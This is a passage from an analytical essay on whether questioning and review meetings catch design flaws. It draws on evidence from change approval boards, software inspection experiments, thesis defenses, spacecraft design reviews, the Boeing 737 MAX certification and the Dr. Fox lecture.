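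Most organizations have not adopted such thorough methods. *Software Architecture Review (2009)*, a survey of practitioners, found that they mostly relied on informal judgment and experience and rarely used reviewers from outside the project. Cusick's company is fairly typical in using a checklist. Staff added many of its questions only after a failure had reached customers, so the list is good at preventing repeats of past mistakes, while scenarios let reviewers ask about failures that have not happened yet.

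### The case against approval boards

Some of the best-known criticism of review boards comes from research on a different kind, the change advisory board, which decides whether a team may release a finished change into a live system. In *Streamlining change approval*, DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research program that surveys software professionals, summarizes its 2019 results. Organizations that required approval from a board or a senior manager outside the team delivered software more slowly, and DORA found no evidence that their changes failed less often. It also found support for the idea that slow approval might do harm by leading teams to release changes in large batches, which are riskier.

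Earlier surveys had similar findings. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes the 2018 book *Accelerate*, by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, which used survey data from 2014 to 2017. The book found that external approval correlated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that failed. Forrester's *The New Change Management* likewise reports that sending every change to a board, regardless of risk, had no correlation with availability or failure rates. But Forrester also found that effective change management in general was strongly correlated with better availability, so its criticism applies to the indiscriminate use of boards, not to all change controls.

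Boards also rarely reject changes. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a regulator's finding that change boards approved more than 90 percent of the major changes they reviewed, and that at some firms the board rejected no changes in 2019. A high approval rate is weak evidence against the boards by itself, because teams may prepare more carefully when they expect questions, or withdraw a bad proposal before the meeting. It is stronger evidence alongside the surveys, which found no sign that careful preparation was reducing failures.

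The surveys show correlations, and the causation could run partly the other way. Octopus Deploy notes that some companies set up a board after a series of failed releases. If companies with release problems are more likely to have boards, boards will look less effective than they are.

I would apply these results to architecture boards only cautiously. A change board sees a finished change shortly before release and can do little except approve or delay it, whereas an architecture board can see a design before anyone has built it. The outcome the surveys measured also misses many global flaws. The shop's order program could have gone live without trouble and counted as a successful change, even though customers would have started paying twice the next time the network lost an acknowledgment. A board that prevented this would have done something valuable without necessarily lowering the failure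 rate of releases.

DORA's criticism that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications does apply to architecture reviews. The Microsoft board that reviewed two or three projects in half a day each month had perhaps two hours for each. An ATAM team spends about three days on one system while the architect traces scenarios through it, and still depends on the architect's knowledge. A board with two hours and a slide presentation is likely to hear mostly what the team already believes.

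Some practitioners would keep the questioning but drop the requirement for approval. *Technology Decision Making and Architecture Reviews* proposes that reviewers give feedback the team is free to ignore. Designers then have one less reason to be guarded, since they can admit a doubt without risking permission to proceed. But a team can also ignore a correct warning, and may be tempted to when it is under time pressure, as all the teams in the SEI's 18 evaluations were.

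DORA itself would keep change boards to coordinate teams and to weigh business risk against speed. Coordination matters for global flaws like the double charge because different teams often own the parts, and each team may review only its own part.

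## The case that careful reading finds the flaws and the meeting adds little

In *Active Design Reviews* (1985), David Parnas and David Weiss argued that large design review meetings can discover only so much, because reviewers find errors by studying and using the documents, and a big meeting gives them little reason to do either. They were working on a US Naval Research Laboratory project to redevelop the flight software for the Navy's A-7E aircraft, and they changed how the project reviewed its designs. If they are right, much of the apparent value of questioning an author comes from having read the work first.

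### Making the reviewers answer

In the conventional review that Parnas and Weiss describe, reviewers receive a mass of detailed documentation three or four weeks before the meeting. The reviewers, many of them administrators with no training in software development, read what they can, which is often very little. At the meeting, the designers give a tutorial, and the reviewers ask whatever they think will help them follow it. A round-table discussion then produces a list of suggestions.

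Parnas and Weiss gave nine reasons why such reviews miss errors. One is that when every reviewer is responsible for the whole design, nobody examines any part closely. The designers wait for the reviewers to raise problems, and a reviewer who is unsure of the design's goals can avoid embarrassment by staying quiet. A crowded room also makes it hard to pursue one detail for long. The reason most relevant to global flaws is that designers leave some of their assumptions unstated, so the errors that follow from those assumptions are easy to miss.

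Their remedy is to have the designers question the reviewers instead. The designers write questionnaires, and the reviewers use the documents to answer them in writing. Each reviewer gets a narrow task that suits their expertise. The designers then read the answers and discuss them with reviewers one at a time or in small groups, where a reviewer may have to defend an answer.

In one questionnaire, Parnas and Weiss ask reviewers about each function that a module (a separate part of the program) offers to other modules: "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" They contrast this with asking whether an assumption justifies the function. A reviewer could say yes to that without opening the document, but has to find and name the assumptions to answer the question Parnas and Weiss used.

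For example, one function in the flight software, INMODE, takes the name of an operating mode and reports whether the system is in that mode. The designers listed three assumptions behind it: the system is always in at least one mode, the module can always tell whether the system is in a particular mode, and switching between modes takes no time. If they had left out the third, a reviewer looking for the assumptions INMODE depends on should notice that nothing explains what it reports during a switch. A reviewer who skimmed the page could easily miss the gap, because the function looks simple and has a clear name.

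This approach should suit global flaws, because Parnas and Weiss define the interface between two modules as the assumptions that the programmers of one make about how the other behaves. A wrong assumption of that kind caused the double charge in the order system. Another of their questionnaires has a reviewer check that a module's list contains every assumption that the programs using it will need. A reviewer doing this for the payment program would have to consider that the order program needs repeated messages to be harmless, an assumption that would be missing from the list. The reviewer would have to know that the order program resends messages, but would not have to think of the lost acknowledgment unprompted.

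Dividing up the reading can also cause reviewers to miss flaws. The part of the flight software that dealt with the aircraft's devices had 23 submodules, and reviewers examined each one's interface separately. A flaw that involves three of them might not fall within anyone's task. Parnas and Weiss recognized that such focused reviews could miss a problem because nobody had written a question about it, so they also asked a few people to review the design as a whole.

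They reported that active reviews found many more errors than conventional ones would have, but they gave no counts and were judging their own method. They kept the conversation between designer and reviewer, but made it smaller and held most of it after the reading. Their experience is therefore better evidence for reading before the conversation than for eliminating the conversation.

### Counting faults in software inspections

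Software inspections offer a way to measure what a meeting adds. In an inspection, several reviewers separately read the same document for faults, then meet to go through it together. If the reviewers record the faults they find while reading, researchers can calculate the "meeting gain rate", the share of all the faults found that someone first noticed in the meeting.

Lawrence Votta of AT&T's Bell Laboratories published such a calculation in 1993. According to *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* (McCarthy, Porter and colleagues, 1995), he studied 20 design inspections and found an average gain rate of about 5 percent, meaning that reviewers already knew of about 19 of every 20 faults before they met.

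Votta helped conduct a later study at AT&T that seemed to contradict this. In more than 100 code inspections, the average gain rate was 33 percent. Reviewers found nothing new in many of the meetings, but a few meetings had gain rates as high as 80 percent.

McCarthy and colleagues could not find a simple explanation, but they noticed that high gains were strongly associated with particular developers. When asked how they worked, some developers said they looked for faults while reading. Others said they read only to become familiar with the code and looked for faults in the meeting. A developer who waits until the meeting to look for faults will find them there, but might have found just as many alone.

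The researchers had usable field notes on 40 percent of the code inspections. In those, only 30 percent of the meeting gains came during or right after a visible group discussion. If the same was true of the rest, discussion accounted for about a tenth of all the faults found (30 percent of the 33 percent that were meeting gains), and reviewers found the other meeting gains because they were looking at the code again. This estimate could be too low, since something said early in a meeting might help a reviewer find a fault much later.

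McCarthy and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the effect of talking from the effect of a second look. Twenty-one graduate students, in teams of three, inspected two short specifications, one for a system that monitors water levels and one for a car's cruise control. The researchers knew of 42 faults in the first and 26 in the second, none of them planted. Each inspection had two phases of up to two and a half hours each. In one method, the reviewers read only to prepare and then met to look for faults. In another, they looked for faults alone and then met. In the third, they looked for faults alone in both phases.

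| Average share of known faults found | Prepare, then meet | Search alone, then meet | Search alone twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water-level monitor | 38% (1 team) | 29% (1 team) | 47% (4 teams) |
| Cruise control | 15% (4 teams) | 23% (2 teams) | 42% (1 team) |
| Both, as reported | 19% | 23% | 46% |

The bottom row makes meetings look worse than they were. Teams found a larger share of the faults in the water-level document with every method, and four of the five inspections without a meeting happened to use that document, while four of the five in the first column used the cruise control document. Searching alone twice still did best on each document, but three of the six averages are each based on only one team. The reviewers who only prepared before meeting also could not take notes as they read, which probably made their meetings less productive.

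Later results mostly agree. In a summary for the University of Maryland, Adam Porter reports that he repeated the experiment with 27 professional developers and inspections without meetings again found more defects. In a case study of about 3,000 industrial inspections, he and his colleagues found that those without meetings did as well as those with them. Porter and Votta tested different reading techniques on 48 students and then on 18 professionals. They found that meetings produced no net improvement, because the new faults that teams found were offset by faults that one reviewer had noticed while reading but that were missing from the team's final list.

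Johnson and Tjahjono (1998), in *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?*, ran an independent experiment with 24 groups of three. Meetings took significantly more effort and did not find significantly more defects. But they were significantly better at weeding out false positives (reported defects that aren't real), and participants preferred them. Porter and Johnson (1997), in *Assessing Software Review Meetings*, compared the results of their separate experiments. A column in Communications of the ACM quotes their verdict that meetings were "neither more effective nor less effective" than individuals working separately. The column also cites research showing that meetings delayed projects by an average of two weeks because participants had to coordinate their schedules.

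These experiments are good evidence that reviewers find few extra faults by talking to one another. They are weaker evidence about questioning an author, because in the experiment by McCarthy and colleagues, the people who wrote the specifications did not attend the meetings. If the document didn't answer a student's question, nobody in the room could answer it from the unwritten knowledge that Naur attributed to authors.

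The totals also don't show whether meetings find different faults. Two reviewers might find a global flaw by combining what each has noticed. McCarthy and colleagues looked for faults that depended on a meeting in this way. Nine of the 42 faults in the water-level document and three of the 26 in the cruise control document were found more often with a meeting than without, but with so few teams this could easily be chance. Their simulations showed that a meeting would have to raise the chance of finding such a fault by about half for the experiment to detect the effect reliably. Porter later reported no convincing evidence that meetings were better for finding particular faults. Still, a modest advantage for global flaws could have gone unnoticed, especially in specifications of 24 and 31 pages, which one person can read from beginning to end.

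Removing false positives may matter more for global flaws than for other faults. Someone who has read only the order program has good reason to report a possible double charge, even if the payment program prevents it by checking order numbers. A large system has many such connections, so careful readers of its separate parts could produce a long list of suspected faults, most of them harmless. The designer can shorten the list quickly by showing each reader the relevant page. Without that help, a team might waste weeks checking the list or start to ignore it.

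According to University of Maryland slides on this research (2010), the reviewers' expertise explains an inspection's findings better than the structure of the process does. This fits Parnas and Weiss's advice to write down what kind of reviewer each task needs before choosing anyone.

### Verdicts before and after a defense

Nobody seems to have counted the faults in theses this way, but some researchers have compared verdicts before and after a defense. The University of South Australia (UniSA) has required a defense since 2016. Two examiners read the thesis, and each sends the university a preliminary report and a recommendation. They then question the candidate for 90 to 120 minutes, usually by video, and agree on a result.

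*Does the viva matter?* (2025), by Alistair McCulloch, Cassandra Loeser and Rachel Bageas, evaluates the change. Student Voice AI's *Viva results and candidate experience need separate scrutiny* (2026) summarizes its findings on 357 candidates examined between 2019 and 2023. After the defense, 232 candidates (65 percent) kept the result from the preliminary recommendations, 120 (34 percent) received a higher one and 5 (1.4 percent) a lower one.

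These figures support only part of the claim that the meeting adds little. The result changed for about a third of the candidates, so the meeting was not a formality. But if the examiners had often discovered serious flaws by asking questions, we would expect them to have lowered many more than five results.

UniSA's rules help explain why so few did. Under its *Oral Defence of the Thesis in Research Degrees* (2023), the defense does not go ahead as scheduled if examiners recommend a fail or a lower degree in their preliminary reports, although the candidate can request one. The 357 therefore probably include few of the weakest theses. Candidates also receive the examiners' reports, without the recommendations, at least ten working days before the defense. This gives them time to prepare answers to every objection in the reports, so they are most likely to struggle with questions that an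 examiner first thinks of on the day.

How the evaluation defined the preliminary result also matters. *Preparing for your Oral Defence* (McCulloch and Bageas, 2024), a presentation for candidates that draws on the same data, charts the university's examination results. For theses examined without a defense, it uses the lowest of the examiners' recommendations. If the comparison for defended theses also started from the lowest, it would produce many rises and almost no falls. For example, if one examiner recommended minor corrections and the other major ones, the preliminary result would be major corrections. If the examiners then settled on minor corrections, that would count as a rise even if nothing the candidate said made any difference. A fall would require both examiners to settle on something worse than either had recommended. UniSA says one of the defense's main objectives is to help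 the examiners agree, so some of the 120 rises may have come from the examiners' discussion with each other.

Three of Houston's ten British vivas changed the result, a similar share. Houston says in UKCGE's *Dr Gillian Houston on doctoral examination* that two of the changes were for the better and one was for the worse. Ten cases are too few to establish a rate: even if they had been a random sample, they would be compatible with vivas changing anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent of results.

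Eleven of the people she interviewed volunteered rough percentages for how much the thesis and the viva contribute to the overall judgment. On average they gave the thesis 79.5 percent and the viva 20.5 percent, and nobody gave the thesis less than 70 percent. One examiner disagreed strongly and called the viva far more important than the thesis. This examiner reasoned that if a poor candidate had a very good thesis, the supervisor had probably written much of it.

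Houston also watched one viva in which minor corrections became major ones, presumably her one change for the worse. The examiners had already seen from the thesis that the statistical analysis was inadequate, but they did not know why. Their questions revealed that the candidate "literally didn't know enough" about statistics. This viva therefore supports careful reading as a way to find flaws, and questioning as a way to assess the candidate.

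The viva matters most when the thesis has already raised doubts. One examiner told Houston that it is close to a formality when the thesis is sound, but that when they had serious doubts, they expected to decide only about three-quarters of the way through. In another case, the examiners grew more confident as the viva went on, but needed much of it to satisfy themselves that the candidate understood the results in the thesis. An average over all candidates would not show this difference. Even so, Houston says that a viva would rarely save a thesis that was going to fail.

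Poole, in *Examining the doctoral viva*, questioned staff in education departments at 16 English universities and found contrasting views of the viva's purpose, value and reliability. Carolyn Jackson and Penny Tinkler had surveyed British academics and candidates some years earlier and also found no consensus on the viva's role.

### Australia's experience without a defense

Australia seems to offer a test of whether universities can do without the meeting, because its universities long relied mostly on examiners' written reports. According to the University of Western Australia, people traditionally attributed this to the country's remoteness, which video calls have made much less of an obstacle.

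Several Australian universities have introduced a compulsory oral examination for the PhD. The University of Adelaide requires one, the University of Melbourne requires one for its newer candidates, and the Australian National University requires one for candidates who started from July 2024. ANU (2025) explains that an oral examination is standard internationally and among Australia's leading research universities, and that it improves the candidate's experience of being examined. Neither reason suggests that written examination was letting bad theses through.

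That only weakly supports relying on reading. A university would have trouble noticing flaws that its examiners had missed, so the lack of reports doesn't mean such flaws were rare. Universities may also want the meeting for other purposes, such as confirming who wrote the thesis. *Preserving doctoral integrity* (2025) draws on interviews with 21 examiners in Britain, New Zealand and the Mediterranean region, and one theme was the rise of generative AI.

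A better test would compare the flaws that later readers found in defended and undefended theses. UniSA examined 646 doctoral theses between 2019 and 2023, and only 357 of the candidates appear in the comparison of results before and after a defense. Comparing those candidates' theses with the rest would be unfair, because the two groups differ in other ways. Candidates who started before 2016 could choose whether to have a defense, so many of those without one had probably taken longer to finish. Theses with very poor preliminary reports would also usually not have had a defense.

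### What a verdict leaves out

A defense can improve a thesis without changing its result. Candidates who know that two experts will question them may take more care over a weak chapter. Any such improvement happens before the examiners write their preliminary reports, so a comparison of results before and after the meeting can't detect it. Examiners also know that the candidate will have a chance to reply, so some may first recommend a harsher result than they expect to give in the end. That would increase the number of results that rise after the meeting without showing that the examiners learned much from the questioning.

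Official results are also too coarse to show whether the viva changed the corrections. One of Houston's candidates had submitted practical work with a written commentary, and an examiner was unhappy with the range of sources. The examiners used the viva to explore this and other questions about method, then asked the candidate to rewrite the introduction and add to the literature review. The official result was "minor corrections", which doesn't show how much of this the examiners would have requested from their reading alone. If a viva led a candidate to add one sentence that stopped a conclusion from contradicting the method, it would have fixed a global flaw, but the result might stay the same.

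The 120 higher results at UniSA are just as hard to interpret. McCulloch and Bageas tell candidates that the defense is a chance to clear up misunderstandings about their work. Suppose an examiner of the order system reads that it resends messages, overlooks the page on order numbers and recommends major changes. At the meeting, the designer points to the page and the examiner withdraws the objection. The meeting has removed a false positive, as meetings did in Johnson and Tjahjono's experiment. The designer might instead say, without pointing to anything, that the payment program ignores repeats. If this is false but the examiner believes it, the examiner withdraws a correct objection and the result also goes up. The count of higher results doesn't distinguish between these cases. Examiners can also be biased or inconsistent, so the same answer might satisfy one panel and not another.

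Parnas and Weiss's approach would help here too. The examiner can ask, "Which page shows that the payment program ignores repeats?" If the page exists, the author can name it in seconds, and the examiner can then read it.

All of this evidence comes from works that one person could read closely. McCarthy and colleagues gave readers up to two and a half more hours alone with a short specification instead of a meeting, and UniSA normally holds the defense 8 to 12 weeks after sending the examiners a single thesis. When a work is too long for that, several people have to divide the reading, and they can all miss a flaw that shows only when the parts are read together.

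## What design reviews catch and what gets past them

No one person can read the whole design of a spacecraft, so spacecraft are a harder test of reviews than a thesis or a 30-page specification. Supporters of questioning designers expect reviews of a whole design to catch faults in how its parts combine, while supporters of careful reading expect reviews to miss such faults whenever no reviewer has studied both of the connected parts. Engineers have looked for evidence by tracing faults discovered late back to the reviews that missed them.

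### Faults that spacecraft reviews missed

One such study, *Design Review Improvement Recommendations* (Covington, Hogan and colleagues, 2015), examined 170 "design escapes", or design defects found only after the critical design review, when the design should have been final. It came from a working group of several spacecraft contractors and the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government on space programs. The group's members supplied 49 of the escapes and answered 19 questions about each, including where someone should have caught it. The other 121 were anomalies in orbit, from 12 programs. Only 79 of those involved design, and the records are secret and less detailed, so nearly all the useful findings come from the 49.

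Of the 49 escapes, 11 involved interfaces between units, 13 involved an analysis or review that was too narrow, and 10 involved a part used for something it was not meant to do. If all of these were global flaws, they would account for 13 to 34 of the 49, depending on how much the groups overlap. The misused parts resemble the shop's order numbers, which worked until the shop began charging by the parcel. Reviewers of these parts tended to look only at what had changed, without going back to the original requirements and analysis.

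So reviews let some global flaws through. The study can't show how often, because it includes only the faults that reviewers missed. The 11 interface faults they missed could be half of an original 22 or 1 percent of an original 1,100. For the same reason, we can't tell whether reviewers are worse at catching global flaws than other faults.

The reviewers lacked the right skills in 72 percent of the cases that the group blamed on inadequate review. Often, none of them had the needed specialty. For example, one mostly digital unit contained radio amplifiers. Its reviewers knew about digital design and antennas, but none was an expert in radio circuits on a board, which need careful isolation from one another.

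A radio expert would plausibly have caught that fault. But to know how much missing skills matter in general, we would need to know how often successful reviews lacked them too. If 72 percent of all reviews lacked a relevant specialist, we could learn nothing from the figure. Such gaps may well have been common, since the two contractors who described their procedures to Covington and colleagues set no minimum experience for reviewers and reviewed the digital, radio, power, mechanical and software parts of a unit separately.

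The group also looked at engineering models, which are working prototypes that engineers test before building flight hardware. In 21 of the 49 cases, the project had no fully tested model by the critical design review. The group judged that a tested model would have revealed the fault in 19 of those 21. Such a high share is to be expected, because testing eventually found all of these faults. But an earlier test would have found them before anyone built flight hardware, and it would not have depended on what the designers believed about their own design.

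### Reviews of small parts and reviews of the whole

Covington and colleagues concluded that reviews of circuit boards and other small assemblies offered more leverage than milestone reviews. For each fault that got past review, they counted the steps between the review that should have caught it and the point where someone found it. Their nine-step scale puts reviews of circuit boards at step 2, the critical design review of a complete unit at step 6, and operation in orbit at step 9. The average was 5.5 steps for faults in circuit boards and 3.1 for faults in sub-assemblies, which belong at step 4.

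Much of this difference comes from the scale. An escape is defined as a fault found after step 6, so a circuit-board fault must score at least 5 and a sub-assembly fault at least 3. Both averages are barely above these minimums. A fault that belongs at the critical design review can score as little as 1, however serious it is.

The better evidence is the group's judgment that reviewers of a complete unit, or of something smaller, should have caught 76 percent of the escapes. The judges already knew what each fault was, which makes it easy to think that a competent reviewer would have seen it. But there is also good reason to expect small reviews to do better, because their reviewers can study the schematics, simulations and test data, while a milestone meeting often summarizes what smaller reviews have found. At one or both of the contractors, people reviewing a unit didn't look at the layout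 of its circuit boards because they assumed somebody had already checked it.

This finding does not mean that most of the faults were local. The radio amplifiers and digital circuits were on the same small assembly, but the problem still lay in how they fit together. A small review can catch a global flaw if the reviewers can see both sides of the connection, though it can't do much about a connection that leads out of the unit.

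According to Chao (2003), NASA's practices gave small reviews little protection. Most interviewees were confident in the formal milestone reviews, and they generally believed that the right people should catch every problem. But some said the milestone reviews were valuable mostly because they forced teams to prepare. One project manager called reviews "dangerous" because a team might assume that the review would catch everything.

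The informal peer reviews that came before the milestones typically lasted about two hours and involved four to eight people, who got a day to a week of notice. Most reviewers did not prepare. Projects often cut peer reviews when money ran short, and some subsystems never had one. Yet many people at NASA thought peer reviews gave the most benefit for the least effort.

Chao also found that the style of questioning affected what reviewers covered. Some reviewers questioned designers like prosecutors, going into great detail but only in one or two areas, usually the ones they knew best. Friendlier reviews, which some people called "group hug" reviews, covered the topics more evenly. Neither style seems ideal for finding global flaws. A prosecutorial reviewer who knows only the payment program might question its designer for an hour without learning that the order program resends messages, and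 a friendly group might discuss both programs without examining either closely enough.

Reviewers missed a global flaw in NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter. The project was using two different sets of measurement units, either of which would have been fine if everyone had used it. Key people were also absent from critical design reviews.

### When each reviewer has part of the design

If nobody can read everything, reviewers have to tell one another what they have read. But psychologists have found that groups tend to discuss what all members already know and neglect what only one member knows. Wetmore and Summers (2004), in *Influence of Group Cohesion and Information Sharing on Effectiveness of Design Review*, tested whether this matters in a design review.

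In the experiment, engineering students reviewed the design of a drive mechanism for a self-propelled lawn mower, which had about 40 known problems. Many were conflicts between documents, such as a parts list that disagreed with a drawing. The documents came in four packets, for development, manufacturing, purchasing and document control. In some groups of four, every student received all the packets two days before the review. In others, each student received two packets or only one. Each group then had 35 minutes to list the problems, with one copy of every packet on the table.

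Wetmore and Summers expected students to share more information and find more problems if they knew the others had different information. But across 34 groups, those in which every student had read all the material, or at least half of it, seemed to find more problems than those in which each student had read one packet. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five, and Wetmore and Summers call the effect only possible. Even the best-performing set of groups found less than a third of the problems on average.

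The experiment also can't separate the effect of sharing documents from the effect of having more people read each one. When every student had all four packets, four people studied each document, compared with one when the packets were split. The extra readers might explain the whole difference. Wetmore and Summers also did not report separately on conflicts between documents, the closest thing to global flaws. Their advice to give every reviewer all the documents is reasonable for a lawn mower, but they acknowledge that it would be a burden on a large project.

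### The Boeing 737 MAX

Covington and colleagues excluded software reviews from their study, and only five of their 170 cases involved hardware and software interacting. The best-documented recent failure of that kind is the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA, the US aviation regulator, certified in March 2017. One crashed after taking off from Jakarta in October 2018, and another after taking off from Addis Ababa in March 2019.

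Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. It did this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail. Fortune (2020) reports that in both crashes a single sensor failed and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The FAA asked experts from NASA and aviation authorities around the world to review how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the documents Boeing submitted contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete, integrated function. Together, several decisions that could each look reasonable had hidden the danger.

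The sensors were the same as on the previous 737. Under the rules for modified aircraft, Boeing had to examine whatever it changed and whatever the change affected. MCAS did not affect the sensors, so the rules did not require Boeing to examine them again, even though the sensors affected MCAS.

Boeing had analyzed only the worst combination of sensor failures, in which the sensor on one side stopped working and the one on the other side gave false readings. It already classed that combination as catastrophic, so it saw no need to redo the analysis after adding MCAS. Boeing therefore overlooked the possibility that MCAS had made a lesser failure, a false reading from one sensor, much more dangerous.

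Boeing first designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns and analyzed its safety in that form. During flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, but it considered high speed the critical case and did not update the safety assessment. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of any later version of the software, including the one the FAA certified.

Boeing's remaining assumption was that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in that time, which a pilot could easily correct. Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the pilots would return the stabilizer to its proper position each time. But if they reversed only 0.5 degrees of each 1.1-degree movement, the stabilizer would be 2.4 degrees out of position after four activations.

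A reviewer could have exposed all this by asking, "If one sensor gives a false reading just after takeoff, what will the aircraft do, what will the pilots see and hear, and what happens after they correct it?" To answer, Boeing would have had to follow the false reading from the sensor into MCAS and then into the cockpit, where the same reading was also setting off other warnings. The last part of the question matters most because "the pilots correct it," like "it resends, so no order goes missing," sounds like a complete answer.

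Several groups could have asked at least part of this question. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later investigated what the FAA had known. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), FAA flight-test staff knew that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful in 2016, but key certification engineers did not. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* adds that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system, so the FAA did not focus on it. CBS News reports that one Boeing engineer asked in 2016 about repeated MCAS activations after watching a pilot struggle in a simulator, and that another employee questioned the reliance on one sensor.

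| Who could have asked | What they knew | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing engineers | MCAS could activate repeatedly, and it relied on one sensor | A thorough investigation of their concerns |
| FAA flight-test staff | Boeing had made MCAS more powerful | A safety analysis of the new version |
| FAA certification engineers | MCAS modified an existing system | News of the 2016 change, and a clear description of MCAS's inputs and limits |
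| FAA staff who assessed pilot training | What was in a draft pilots' manual that no longer described MCAS | A full account of what MCAS did |

The FAA also had too few people to ask questions. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 24 engineers for all of the company's airliner programs, while about 1,500 people at Boeing did certification work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents related to MCAS, then handed that responsibility to Boeing. The Columbian reports that several FAA engineers said they didn't get a full picture of how MCAS worked until January 2019, after the first crash.

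The documents may even have made it harder to think of the right question. Chao describes psychological research in which people solving a problem overlooked information missing from a diagram, and sometimes did worse with an incomplete diagram than with none. Experts made the same mistake as novices. An FAA engineer who read about MCAS in pieces, in documents revised from those for the previous 737, could easily have assumed each piece was complete.

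The international experts believed that FAA staff who fully understood MCAS would probably have demanded further analysis, and that this would have led to a safer design. They had the benefit of hindsight, but their belief is reasonable because people at Boeing with less authority had already raised two of the main issues. Questioning Boeing's senior engineers might not have been enough. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* concluded that the aircraft's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it, so he might have given the FAA a wrong answer that he sincerely believed.

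Boeing had a test result that contradicted the assumption about pilots. In 2012, according to CBS News, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the condition "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in six internal reports but did not tell the FAA, and was not required to.

### Expertise, detail and tests

These cases suggest that questioning can catch global flaws when the reviewers have the right expertise, can see the details and can test the answers. Meeting these conditions takes a lot of time. Before a critical design review, Covington and colleagues recommend that reviewers who are new to a project spend at least 60 to 120 hours on each subject area, with the final documents available 30 days ahead. At NASA, by contrast, Chao heard that getting even two hours of some experts' time was a privilege, when a design might take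 two days to understand. An expert with two hours will probably spend them on their own specialty rather than on how it connects to someone else's.

Covington and colleagues found no evidence that holding more reviews, or having more participants in each, reduced the number of escapes. They recommend listing the technologies in the design and using that list to choose reviewers. To catch global flaws, it would help to list the connections as well, and to make sure someone has studied both sides of each one. The connection between the 737 MAX's sensors and its MCAS software would have been one entry on such a list.

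Reviewers also need the right to see the details, which they don't always have. On the Huygens mission to Saturn's moon Titan, NASA's partners refused to show its staff the spacecraft's designs. Chao says this refusal made some problems difficult or even impossible to resolve. The FAA's certification engineers also lacked details about MCAS. They could have demanded more information, but they had little reason to think anything was missing.

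A test can check an answer only if the test conditions are realistic. The Joint Authorities Technical Review points out that a test pilot knows which failure is coming and how to respond, unlike an airline pilot on an ordinary flight. It recommends also testing what happens when pilots don't do what the designers assumed, for example when they don't return the stabilizer to its proper position. Such a test would have challenged Boeing's claim that many activations were no worse than one, even if every engineer believed it.

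After the crashes, the FAA set up a board to examine Boeing's changes to MCAS. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), a discussion with the board in September 2019 led Boeing to write a document explaining how its hazard analyses of the whole aircraft fit together with those of the separate systems. The board also asked for the final version of the MCAS fault trees, which are diagrams of how smaller failures could combine into a dangerous one. Boeing responded with an integrated safety assessment dated August 2020, which the board accepted. The board's questions led Boeing to produce the kind of account that the original reviewers had lacked, but by then the crashes had shown that MCAS needed scrutiny.

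## What a good answer shows about the speaker and about the work

Skeptics of oral questioning think that any speaker, like Boeing's chief project engineer, could sincerely give a wrong answer. They think an answer mostly shows how well the speaker knows the subject, talks and copes with pressure.

### The Dr. Fox lecture

A 1973 experiment seems to support them. Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to lecture on a subject he knew nothing about. Their hypothesis, according to Knight's *The Dr. Fox Effect* (1977), was that an impressive enough lecturer can leave experienced students satisfied that they have learned something even when the content is meaningless.

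The actor, introduced as Dr. Fox, looked distinguished, sounded authoritative and had an impressive fictitious biography. His subject was "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". According to Armstrong (1980), the lecture consisted of double talk, false logic, contradictory statements and irrelevant jokes. It lasted an hour, with 30 minutes for discussion. The 55 people in the three audiences were psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, educators and administrators. They rated the lecture as clear and stimulating in a questionnaire afterwards, and none of them realized it was nonsense.

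The discussion period is the most worrying part, because half an hour of discussion did not expose the actor. Someone who noticed two contradictory statements could have asked how both could be true, which would have tested whether his claims fit together.

The audiences had little chance of exposing the actor, though. Only the first met him in person, and the other two watched a film of the session. They weren't experts in game theory, had no text to compare with his answers, and had not come to judge him. Over 90 percent said the lecture had stimulated their thinking, but Walker points out that nobody asked them whether they had understood it. An examiner who has spent weeks with a thesis in their own field is much harder to fool.

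A later experiment also weakens the usual conclusion drawn from the Doctor Fox lecture. In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014), Peer and Babad showed students the original film and asked how much they had learned. The students enjoyed the lecture, as the first audiences had, but did not believe they had learned anything. FORRT's *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, which records attempts to repeat the study, lists only this one and classes its outcome as mixed.

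So people can enjoy a performance without overrating its content, at least when someone asks them about the content separately. But the headline of Kurtz's (2014) news report on the experiment, *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*, overstates the result. A student who learned nothing might conclude that the lecture was nonsense, or that it was over their head. A reviewer who can't follow a specialist's answer could draw either conclusion too, and Parnas and Weiss noticed that people in review meetings often stay quiet to avoid embarrassment.

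### The Bogdanov theses

Expert examiners have had similar trouble. Igor and Grichka Bogdanov, twin brothers who presented science programs on French television, wrote doctoral theses at the University of Burgundy on the origin of the universe. Grichka received a doctorate in mathematics in 1999. Igor's examiners did not pass him at first, but he could still earn the degree by publishing three articles in peer-reviewed journals. He did, and received a doctorate in physics in 2002. Both got the lowest passing grade.

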